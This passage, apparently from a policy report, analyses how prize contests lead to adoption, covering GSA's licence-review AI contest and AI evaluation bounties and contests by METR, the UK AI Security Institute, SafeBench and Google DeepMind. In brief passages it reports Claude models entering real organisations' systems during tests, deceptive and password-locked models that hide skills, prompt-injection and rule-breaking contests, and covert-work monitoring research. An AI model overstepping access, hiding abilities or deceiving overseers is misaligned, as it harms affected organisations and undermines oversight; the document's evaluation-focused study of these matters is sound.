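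The evidence for the behaviour is strong, because Lifshitz-Assaf compared people's words with their project records over several years, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. She judged people's professional identity partly from what they said about the contests, and someone who had already started using outside solutions might begin to talk like a solution seeker. She describes the two changes as reinforcing each other. Lack of time probably also mattered, since one lead scientist mentioned 12 other things he had to work on. The percentages are based on numbers of people, so they don't show how many of the nine full or partial solutions NASA went on to use.

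*A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers to Open Innovation* (Lifshitz-Assaf, Tushman and Lakhani, 2018), a shorter article for managers, recommends celebrating people who find solutions elsewhere and rewarding them financially. This seems reasonable, but the study did not test it, because NASA did not change its reward system during that time. A cheaper step would be to choose a challenge owner who has already worked in several fields.

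Sponsors also have to decide who should judge the entries. Angelo Rigillo of the energy company Enel told the National Academies' workshop that judges should come from inside the organisation, because insiders best understand why it needs a solution. But some of the NASA staff who most favoured contests opened the judging to outsiders because they feared their own bias. A sponsor could use its engineers' knowledge while limiting their bias by having them set the criteria and then score the entries alongside an in-house solution, without knowing which is which.

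### What should the handover include?

Even a willing adopter has to turn an entry into something it can run, and the contest rules can make this much easier. Under the US Code (2019), a federal agency must first get the entrant's permission. It is in the strongest position to do so before the contest, when it can make consent a condition of entry. After the award, a winner who knows that the agency depends on the entry can ask for more. But demanding too much from entrants may put off companies that hope to sell their work. NASA lets entrants in its Centennial Challenges keep their intellectual property, which makes sense when it wants them to build businesses.

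The adopter also needs working code and an explanation of it. *Code submission format*, from the data-science contest company DrivenData, requires entrants to submit Python programs that run in a standard software environment. Each program must finish within four hours, using one modest graphics processor and no network access. An entry that passes has at least run on a computer other than its author's. Under another set of DrivenData's rules, winners receive the prize money only if they complete a documentation template and release their work under an open-source licence. This is a good time to ask for documentation, because winners still remember how their code works and have a reason to write it down.

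Security approval can take longer than the contest. Before a US agency runs new software on its data, staff normally have to document and test the system, and a senior official has to accept the risk in writing. An entry that sends text to a commercial AI model also raises questions about where the data goes. GSA is considering a contract clause on protecting government data in large language models, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, sent comments on it in August. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the clause could apply even to contracts that are not for AI services, and that a government employee's question to a supplier's chatbot would probably count as government data. A winning team that built on another company's model might have to renegotiate with that company before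 accepting a contract. Entrants should know about these rules before they choose a model.

The winner may also have to help with installation, but winning a prize does not oblige them to. The sponsor can hold back part of the purse until the entry works on the adopter's system, or pay for support separately. It should also have one of its own staff learn how the entry works, since a small team may break up or take other jobs.

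Finally, the agency needs a legal way to pay for further work. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that an $8 million contract funded work to prepare the hacking system Mayhem for production before its larger defence contract. The Army's xTech contests can lead to development contracts for small businesses, and one contest is linked to an existing programme that supplies AI for electronic warfare. An agency can also design a contest to meet the legal requirements for competitive purchasing, so that it can buy from a winner without a second competition.

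Richard Dunn, DARPA's former chief lawyer, told the National Academies' workshop that the Defense Department can fund further development by the winner or by another competitor. This is useful because the second-best entry may be cheaper to install.

### The licence-review contest at GSA

The General Services Administration's 2020 contest is a good test of these terms because its prize money was only $20,000. When a federal agency buys software, a contracting officer has to check the supplier's licence agreement for terms the government can't accept, such as an open-ended promise to cover the supplier's legal costs. The check took seven to 14 days, according to GSA (2020). The agency asked for software that would use AI to find the unacceptable terms.

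GSA's challenge on end-user license agreements offered $2,500 to each of three teams and another $12,500 to one of them (FedScoop, *GSA challenges developers to speed up end-user license agreement reviews*). Dev Technology took first place, ahead of Gaussian Solutions and Team SoKat. There were 20 entries, although GSA had provided only several thousand rows of text as training data. Several teams started with a language model already trained on other text (FedScoop, *GSA challenge found industry machine-learning models can make do with limited training data*). One team made extra examples by translating clauses into other languages and back into English, which changed the wording but kept the meaning.

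GSA did several things that should have helped adoption. According to its *AI/ML Challenge* (2020), GSA's technology office ran the contest with staff from the division that buys information technology, so people who knew the work were involved. The rules required a user interface that GSA could use to process documents, so a contracting officer would not have to run code. CSET reports that GSA was able to license all three winning solutions.

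Public records don't show that any of the winning tools went into regular use. After the contest, GSA officials said they had learned, among other things, that companies "could actually do this", and they discussed turning the lessons into requirements. They described the contest as a step before pilots and full production. GSA's *AI Inventory*, as of November 2024, did not name any of the winning tools. It did list CALI, a program for checking suppliers' proposals, which GSA was training on sample licence agreements. The inventory doesn't record who built CALI or whether it drew on the contest.

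GSA may have used a winning entry for a while and dropped it before 2024, or used its ideas in a later tool. On the available evidence, though, GSA got a cheap and convincing demonstration from the contest, and the licences removed only one of the obstacles to using it.

An invented example shows how large the others could be. Suppose GSA reviews 500 agreements a year and the winning tool saves three hours on each. At $80 an hour, that saves $120,000 a year. Integration and security approval cost $250,000, maintenance costs $60,000 a year, and GSA expects to replace the tool in five years regardless.

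| | In use immediately | In use after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of use | 5 | 4 |
| Staff time saved | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| Integration and approval | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Maintenance | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Net benefit | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

A year's delay makes the tool not worth installing, even though it works just as well and the licence is already in place. GSA could have reduced that risk by starting the security review during the contest, perhaps for the three finalists only. If it had not budgeted for integration, it would have needed to find more than 12 times the purse.

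The saving could easily be smaller too. FedScoop notes that contracting officers may also need to get a legal review and negotiate with the supplier to remove a clause. Software that finds the clause in seconds doesn't shorten those steps, so a 14-day review might still take most of 14 days.

### What if the adopter is another body?

A sponsor that doesn't plan to use the winning entry itself can't order anyone else to use it, but it can involve the intended adopter before the contest begins. According to the Congressional Research Service, US agencies have been able since 2017 to ask other agencies, state and local governments, companies and charities for money towards a contest. A contribution shows that the adopter is interested, but under the law the money goes towards the prize and the cost of running the contest, neither of which reduces the cost of integration. A hospital group with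 $100,000 to spare would probably do more for adoption by reserving it for installation and lending the contest an engineer and some realistic cases.

The sponsor must also obtain rights that it can pass on. In a contest for road-safety tools, the US transport department asked for a licence to use the entries for government purposes and limited rights to distribute them to certain other bodies (USDOT, *Clarification of Intellectual Property Rights for All Participants*). A licence for the department alone would have been little use to others who wanted to run the tools.

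Sometimes a sponsor's supplier adopts the winner's work. Peter Homer, an unemployed engineer, won NASA's spacesuit glove contest and used the prize money to start a company that later provided gloves to the firms that make NASA's suits. A supplier already has the customer, the factory and the safety paperwork, so introducing a winner to one may be more useful than offering a second prize.

Adoption is harder when there are thousands of possible adopters and few have their own engineers, as with police and fire services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs contests for their communications equipment, working with the authority responsible for the national first-responder network. Sarah Hughes of NIST told the workshop that NIST was trying out technical assistance for winners after the award.

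The sponsor can also pay to make an entry easier for everyone to install. DrivenData planned to refine the best entries from a 2026 contest on recognising children's speech and release them as an open-source software library. If 50 organisations would each have spent $10,000 tidying up the winning code, the sponsor could do it once for $100,000 and save them up to $500,000 in total. Someone would still have to maintain the library, most obviously the sponsor, at least until an adopter depends on it enough to take over.

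## Have contests produced AI evaluations that evaluators use?

Evaluators of AI models use tests that outsiders wrote for money, including a few that won prizes, but tests that they use because of a prize are much harder to find.

Four programmes have enough public records to compare. METR and the UK AI Security Institute each offered bounties for tests they planned to run themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Google DeepMind each held a contest with a fixed prize fund, and neither named an organisation that would run the winning tests.

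| Programme | Payment | Intended user | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task bounty, until November 2024 | $300 for each hour a professional would need | METR | METR's measurements of AI agents |
| UK AI Security Institute's bounty, 2024–25 | Usually £3,000 to £15,000 a test, plus £2,000 for computing | The institute | Unclear |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 for eight winners | Anyone | At least four winners, by AI developers |
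| Google DeepMind's hackathon, 2026 | $200,000 in 14 prizes | Not named | Unclear |

### METR's bounty

METR measures what AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) can do without help. For example, it wants to know whether an agent could copy itself onto a new server. This requires many varied tasks, so METR offered outsiders at least $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task they submitted. Contributors had to keep their tasks off the public web so that models would not learn the answers in training.

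METR asked for tasks in software engineering, hacking and cybercrime, among other fields. It mostly wanted hard tasks, because it could often simplify them without much trouble. In a smaller bounty for code with very difficult bugs, METR offered $60 per hour of preparation or $200, whichever was more, for each example.

METR had paid over $100,000 for tasks by the time it stopped taking submissions in November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for the decision, but it invites people to build tasks on contract instead. One possible reason is that METR can tell a contractor which task it needs next and ask for repairs later, whereas a bounty brings in whatever people choose to send.

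Outsiders' tasks went into HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses HCAST to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fit this curve to each model's results:

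probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50 per cent. If β is 1 and a model's horizon is one hour, its chance of completing a four-hour task is 20 per cent.

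HCAST supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the 2025 study. Kwa and colleagues don't separate the tasks that came through the bounty from those that METR's staff and contractors wrote, so the bounty's share is unclear. The amount paid doesn't reveal the share either, because $100,000 would buy about 42 eight-hour tasks or 333 one-hour tasks at the standard rate, and HCAST contains tasks of very different lengths.

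METR has regularly used the suite that these tasks helped to build. It has published time horizons for dozens of models, including GPT-5, which it evaluated before OpenAI released it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). It has also reused HCAST tasks in research on whether one AI model can notice another secretly working on something else. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites the bounty's published requirements among the principles for choosing tasks, so the requirements remained in use after the bounty ended.

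### What METR had to add to the tasks

Besides the task itself, METR needs a human baseline to interpret a model's score. This baseline is the measured time that skilled people take on the same task. In 2025 Kwa wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on these timings, and additional money on the bounty and on the software for timing people. The timings alone therefore cost more than the $100,000 that METR had announced in bounty payments. They are part of the integration cost *I* in the adopter's condition, and a sponsor that budgeted only for the bounty would not have known how difficult its tasks were.

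Kwa was replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), which describes a problem with how METR paid for tasks. The contributor had to recruit a tester to try the task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. Nobody completed the task in METR's own timed attempts, so METR relied mainly on the tester's report. METR recorded 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard version, which can't be right.

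Abstractapplic is confident that both of them reported honestly but dislikes a rule that depends on their honesty. The damage to METR's published findings was probably small, because the overall trend hardly changed when abstractapplic left out every task without a proper timing. The models of early 2025 nearly always failed the longest tasks, so it mattered little whether one of those tasks would take a person 10 hours or 18. The difference would matter more for a model that could do them.

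By January 2026 METR had added to its suite 73 more HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, and had removed 15 tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that about a month later the suite was already close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to tell them apart. METR (2026) also found that its results had become more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones.

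In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best model in early 2025 had a time horizon of about one hour, so reaching that limit took four doublings. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, four doublings take 12 to 17 months, and METR issued the warning after about 14.

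Replacing the tasks with longer ones would be expensive. At the bounty's rate, a task that takes a professional a month, or 167 hours, would cost about $50,000. Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, so a single timed attempt would add $24,000. METR also had to set aside more than a third of the attempts on HCAST because they produced no usable time. The bounty provided tasks that METR could use for a year or two, but at the same rate it could buy very few tasks hard enough for later models.

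### The UK institute's bounty

The UK AI Security Institute opened a similar programme in autumn 2024, with advice from METR. The institute wanted tests of what models can do autonomously, such as replicating themselves across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds, which are the tools and instructions that help a model work through a long task. An evaluator who tests a model without a good scaffold may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something.

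Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the institute's technical staff reviewed. Those who went on to build a test received £2,000 for computing and could get feedback as they worked. They used the institute's template and followed its written quality standard, and scaffolds had to run in Inspect, the institute's open-source software for evaluating models. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test.

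METR's payment depended on how long the task would take a professional, while the institute's depended mainly on how long the test took to build. For a test that took 40 hours to build, the institute would pay £4,000 to £8,000. METR would pay $2,400 if the test would take a professional eight hours, but only $300 if it would take one. METR's rule gave people a strong reason to write long tasks, which were scarce. The institute's rule was fairer to someone with a good idea for a short test, although it too relied on contributors to report their hours honestly.

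The required software probably mattered as much as the money. METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 and had moved its tasks to Inspect by January 2026. To check that the change hadn't distorted its results, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect. Both figures are well within the margin of error, but METR had to do a lot of work to learn that. A test that runs in the adopter's software from the beginning avoids most of this work.

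The institute's bounty had better conditions for adoption than almost any other contest described so far, because the adopter wrote the specification and its own engineers reviewed each design. Interest was also high, and the institute extended the first deadline by two weeks as a result. However, it is unclear how many tests the institute bought or whether any became part of its regular work. In April 2025, about a month after the last bounty submissions were due, the institute introduced RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests. Self-replication was one of the bounty's examples, but that doesn't show that RepliBench includes any of the bounty's tests.

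Like METR, the institute has a good reason to keep the tests private. But it could publish how many it paid for and how many are still in use without revealing anything about their contents.

### SafeBench and its winners

SafeBench had a broader purpose. The Center for AI Safety opened the contest in March 2024 with funding from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) that measure AI safety. Entrants could submit a benchmark they had already published if it came out after the contest opened. They normally had to release their code and data, with possible exceptions for tests of dangerous capabilities.

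The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter from April 2025, announced eight winning benchmarks from nearly 100 submissions. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate, but the criteria did not include whether any evaluator planned to use it.

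One of the first-prize winners, Cybench, already had important users. It contains 40 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. Professionals had solved these challenges in four hacking contests, so Cybench is partly a product of earlier competitions. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* explains that the law student Andy Zhang built it with computer science students and several professors.

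By the time of the award, the US and UK government institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench to evaluate models. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations with it in February 2025, two months before the winners were announced. Cybench then became a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) both have sections on it.

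Even a popular public benchmark took some work to run. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges in its April 2026 tests because of infrastructure limits. It also found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, so it had to revise earlier scores.

In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was saturated and no longer informative enough about the best models. The result shows that the model has the skills the challenges require, but Cybench can't measure how far those skills extend beyond the challenges or whether the next model is more dangerous. It may remain useful for testing smaller models that still fail some of the challenges.

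Cybench appeared in August 2024, so it stayed informative for about 20 months. SafeBench announced its winners eight months into that period. If its rules had required entrants to keep their benchmarks unpublished until then, evaluators would have lost two-fifths of the time when Cybench was informative.

At least three other winners have appeared in developers' reports. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 includes scores on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in a document or e-mail can hijack an agent, and on BioLP-bench, which measures how well models find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious flaws in web applications that an agent tries to exploit.

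It is unclear whether evaluators regularly use the other four winners, and some were never meant for testing a new model. Poser, for example, consists of 324 pairs of specially trained models, with one well-behaved model and one deceptive model in each pair. Researchers use the pairs to check whether a method can identify the deceptive one by examining the models' internal workings, so a developer could not just run its latest model through Poser to get a score.

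### What replaced Cybench

Anthropic's newer cybersecurity tests are closer to real attacks. CyberGym, which was also used to test Microsoft's scanner MDASH, has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent, so the test could still distinguish between the two models.

Anthropic built another test from its work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had found flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla repaired them. Anthropic gave newer models the version from before the repairs and 50 types of crash, and tested whether they could turn any into a working attack. Almost every success depended on the same two flaws, so the researchers ran the test again without those flaws.

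This test would have been hard to get from a contest, because it came from flaws that Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic's staff could examine the models' attempts and change the test the same week. An evaluator that can make tests as a by-product of its daily work has less to gain from buying one, which lowers *B* in the adopter's condition.

Evaluators can also turn to specialist companies. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a new attack benchmark in June. Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar benchmarks. Anthropic's later summary of cybersecurity results for Claude Mythos 5.1 highlighted four tests, including ExploitBench and the Firefox test, and did not mention Cybench.

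### Google DeepMind's hackathon

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a list of ten abilities that it considers important for general intelligence and asked the public to build tests for the five whose existing tests were weakest. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists these five as learning, attention, social cognition, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and changing plans. These are not dangerous capabilities in themselves, although better planning could let an agent do more harm.

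The hackathon ran for a month on Kaggle, where entrants could try their tests on leading models. The two best entries for each ability would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by the winner zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the farm. One Claude Haiku model described its half-built farm as a critical mistake but kept building it and lost the chance to recover.

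Turn Bench has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game can last 20 turns or more, so testing one model could require 16,000 replies, many of them long. The developers reduced the computation needed by ending a game once the model could no longer win, and Kaggle increased their computing allowance. Anyone who wanted to run Turn Bench on every new model would need this computation each time.

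Turn Bench would also need more work before it fitted Google DeepMind's plan. Burnell and Kelly want to compare models with a representative sample of adults, but zxsimon tried the games on only five people. zxsimon also accepts that the games don't closely resemble real work, and that it hasn't been shown that the scores would hold up under different instructions. This is reasonable for a month's work, and the test may well have been among the best entries. But an adopter would have to pay for the human sample and the further checks, which could easily cost more than the $10,000 prize.

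Google DeepMind planned to announce the results on 1 June. There seems to be no public record of the company or any other evaluator regularly using a winning test. The contest is recent, so this may change.

Google DeepMind has since returned to Kaggle with a different benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which tests reliability by checking whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) introduced the 544-prompt benchmark in November. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a three-week hackathon will pay $50,000 for tasks that the best models still fail. The company evidently finds such contests worthwhile, but a second hackathon doesn't show that it uses the tests from the first.

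### Did the prizes lead to use?

Anthropic and the two government institutes adopted Cybench before it won, so the award can't have been their reason. The US institute had also used AgentDojo by January 2025, three months before AgentDojo's award. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with the university ETH Zurich, says it had already been released and presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

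SafeBench might still have encouraged people to build these benchmarks. Cybench came out five months after the contest opened, which is long enough for the prize to have influenced its developers, although there is no sign that it did. The prize is less likely to have influenced AgentDojo, whose developers had probably begun well before the contest opened. Their paper was due at NeurIPS in early June 2024, only ten weeks after the opening.

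The award may have led later users, such as xAI and OpenAI, to the winning benchmarks by making them better known. But it is just as plausible that they chose these benchmarks because other evaluators already used them. The Center for AI Safety could investigate this by comparing how often developers use the eight winners and the eight entries that came closest to winning. If the prize matters, developers should use the winners more often, even though the judges thought the other eight were nearly as good. But sixteen benchmarks are too few to settle the question. If developers now used four of the winners and one of the others, for example, a gap at least that large in the winners' favour would occur by chance about one time in seven, even if the prize had no effect.

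A prize for a benchmark that people already use can still do some good, for instance by rewarding students for work that companies rely on. It is also safer for the sponsor, since somebody has already found the benchmark worth running. But the sponsor can't count the existing use as a result of its contest.

AI developers sometimes support a contest before they know what it will produce. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute. It offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules.

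The case that a contest caused its results to be used is strongest for METR's bounty. METR specified the tasks, paid for them and ran them, and few people would have written tasks in its format and kept them secret if it had not asked. But METR could probably have obtained similar tasks by hiring people directly, which it later chose to do.

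## How can judges tell whether a submitted evaluation is good?

The judges of the Netflix Prize could compare every predicted rating with the one the customer had given. Judges of a contest for dangerous-capability evaluations can't do this, because each entry is a test and there is no answer key for how dangerous a model is. The tasks in an entry have right answers, but judges can use these only to check whether a model solved each task, not whether scores of 70 per cent for one model and 30 for another reflect how dangerous the models are.

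Judges therefore have to look for indirect signs of quality. An evaluation is reliable if a model gets about the same score each time someone runs it, and valid if the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that helped fund Cybench, says that models with high scores on a valid evaluation should do well at the real-world activity, and models with low scores should do badly. An evaluation also needs to tell models apart. Leading models would get very steady scores on a spelling test, but they would all score close to 100 per cent, and the scores would reveal nothing about their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

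Judges can easily find some faults in an evaluation before they argue about its validity. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) required of outside submissions. Entrants had to prove that a person or a leading model could complete at least one example, and to check the records of a leading model's attempts for broken tools and failed connections. In a set of 40 examples, solving one is little evidence that the other 39 can be solved, and if two are impossible, a perfect model will score only 95 per cent. Judges may therefore want proof that every example can be solved.

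### Models whose ability the judges already know

Judges can test an entry on models whose relative ability is known, which is the closest thing they have to an answer key. For example, they can run it on three generations of one developer's models and see whether the scores rise. If the oldest model scores highest, either the entry is flawed or it has too few tasks.

Rising scores are weak evidence of validity, however, because newer models are better at nearly everything. A general programming test mislabelled as a test of cyberattacks would pass this check. Comparing two versions of the same model, one with extra training in computer security, would be more informative. Coefficient Giving also points to research on "password-locked" models, which researchers train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Since the researchers know the model has the skill, they can check whether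 a test finds it.

Judges should also test entries with models that entrants could not try. Suppose models A and B are equally able, and each solves a random half of an entrant's 200 draft tasks. B will solve about 50 tasks that A does not. If the entrant keeps only 40 of these, B will score 100 per cent and A will score zero. Entrants can do this without meaning to cheat, by dropping tasks that seem uninformative. Models released after the deadline would reveal the problem, because the entry would not rank them in the expected order.

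### What can 40 tasks show?

Cybench has 40 tasks, which is a plausible size for a contest entry. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points.

Suppose that model A solves 18 of 40 tasks and model B solves 22, a gap of 10 percentage points. Each score has an error of about 8 points, so the gap has an error of about √(8² + 8²), or 11 points. More than 40 per cent of the time, two equally able models would differ by at least four tasks.

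A judge can learn more from the same results by comparing the models task by task. Suppose B solved four more tasks than A. The evidence for B is strongest if B also solved everything that A did, so that the models differ on only four tasks. Even then, if the models were equally able, all four tasks would favour the same one by chance 12.5 per cent of the time. If B instead solved six tasks that A missed, and A solved two that B missed, a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time.

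Running each task several times reduces the uncertainty in a score only modestly, because most of it comes from which tasks the entrant happened to write. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has an even chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, running 40 tasks of this length six times each instead of once would reduce the standard error from 7.9 points to 6.7, and a thousand runs of each would reduce it to about 6.5.

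Adding more tasks is the better remedy. If each model were tested on a separate sample of tasks, judges would need about 190 tasks per model for a 10-point gap to pass the usual test of statistical significance. They would need about 390 per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Few entrants could write so many good tasks, so a small entry is more useful for detecting large differences between models than for ranking similar ones.

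### Does the score say anything about real harm?

AISI tries to start from a specific path to harm and ask which abilities a person or model would need at each step. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its automated tests are meant to indicate where slower methods would find a problem. The slower methods include having specialists probe the model and running "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. If an entry's scores predicted the results of an uplift study, that would be good evidence that the entry is valid. Uplift studies are too slow and expensive to run for every entry, though judges might manage one for a finalist.

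Success and failure may also support different conclusions. If a model fails easy tasks that any attacker would have to complete, an evaluator has some reason to rule out the danger. To conclude that the danger exists, the evaluator needs to see the model succeed on tasks about as hard as a real attack. Coefficient Giving classifies Cybench as a test of a precursor because it does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

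Tests that a computer can score tend to be tidier than real work. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of its tasks. Tidy tasks still have some value, but judges should be wary of an entrant who infers real-world danger directly from them.

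A more worrying error is for an evaluation to miss serious misbehaviour. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had not found signs of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release checks. It had never used a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means. Comparing tests with real events can reveal such gaps, but only after something has gone wrong.

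### Whose time counts as the human baseline?

If an entrant reports that a task takes a person four hours, judges need to know who was timed and how the entrant treated people who gave up. METR, which had spent over $150,000 on human timings by 2025, uses the geometric mean of successful attempts. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. If three people finish in three, four and six hours and two more give up after eight, the geometric mean of the successful attempts is about 4.2 hours. If the two who gave up are counted as taking more than eight hours, the median of all five is six hours. METR considers its conventions reasonable but accepts that other conventions could change its time horizons by more than 25 per cent.

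Witkin thinks the problems are much worse. METR found most of its testers through its employees' professional contacts, and it had only about three successful timings per task. It paid testers by the hour, so a slow worker could still earn more, despite bonuses for success and speed. In a separate comparison on METR's own software, its maintainers worked five to 18 times faster than the hired testers.

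METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single time estimate. If every estimate of how long humans take were five times too long, every model's time horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where specialist knowledge saves more time, so the growth rate could also be wrong. That is possible, but growth would still be rapid after correcting a moderate error of this kind, so Witkin's objection doesn't justify concluding that METR's results are meaningless.

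The defence is also less helpful to someone judging a dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer may promise extra safeguards once a model can do what takes an expert attacker a day, in which case a fivefold error in the baseline matters a great deal. METR compares its times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, which may be the right comparison for only some risks. AISI uses experts or non-experts, depending on whom the risk involves.

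Timing three attempts at each of 40 four-hour tasks would take 480 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $48,000, nearly as much as SafeBench's largest prize. Judges could instead spend $9,600 on timing eight randomly chosen tasks and compare the results with the entrant's figures.

### Has the model already seen the answers?

Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a model look more capable than it is. According to Witkin, METR has acknowledged that about 34 per cent of HCAST tasks had public solutions. The effect on METR's findings seems to have been modest. In a reply to abstractapplic, Kwa reran the analysis using only fully private HCAST tasks and the short tasks METR had written itself. This gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with seven in the original study, but with much wider error bars.

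METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a more ambiguous result. About 15 per cent of the tasks were public, and removing them hardly changed most models' time horizons, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent. METR traced the fall to high scores on one set of public research tasks and thought the scores were legitimate. A gap between a model's scores on public and private tasks is therefore a reason to read its attempts, since the public tasks may suit it better.

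AISI required entrants to put a "canary string", a unique code, in their files. Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it for the code to learn whether the files were included. But the search won't show whether the entrant took a task from an old blog post, or whether somebody later published a summary of the solution. Abstractapplic notes that METR had no way to check whether contributors had reused their ideas elsewhere. The date a task was written is better evidence, because a model can't have trained on a task written after its training ended. Judges can't keep relying on old models, though, so they might ask the entrant for new versions of a few tasks and compare a model's scores on the old and new versions.

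### How soon will the test be too easy?

AISI recommended tests that were unlikely to saturate for 12 to 24 months. Judges can roughly estimate how hard the tasks would have to be. METR estimates that models' time horizons double every 131 days, which is about 18-fold growth in 18 months. If the best model can now complete tasks that take people 16 hours half the time, the hardest tasks would have to take people nearly 300 hours to be equally hard for the best model 18 months from now. The growth rate may change, and METR's figures are mainly for software tasks, but an entry made up of puzzles that take people an afternoon is unlikely to last that long.

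A test becomes less precise well before every model scores 100 per cent. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that early in the year, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extended to 60 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

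Very low scores are uncertain as well. If a model fails all 40 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 7 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time.

### Did the test bring out the model's full ability?

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better instructions, tools and settings. A poor scaffold can make a dangerous model look safe, and Black and colleagues warn that even an overly strict answer format can do the same. Limiting computing can also have this effect. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast it appeared to grow.

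Judges can run a submitted evaluation with a small and a large computing budget for the model being tested. If the score is still rising at the larger budget, they should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives an example from a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal that experts preferred in 48 per cent of pairs at low effort, which is no better than guessing, and in 60 per cent at maximum effort.

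Elicitation can also inflate a score. An entrant who adjusts the instructions until a model passes the tasks has partly fitted the instructions to those tasks. METR and AISI avoid this by using one group of tasks to choose instructions and tools, and another to measure the model. An entry should therefore include some practice tasks that don't count towards the score.

### Models that take shortcuts

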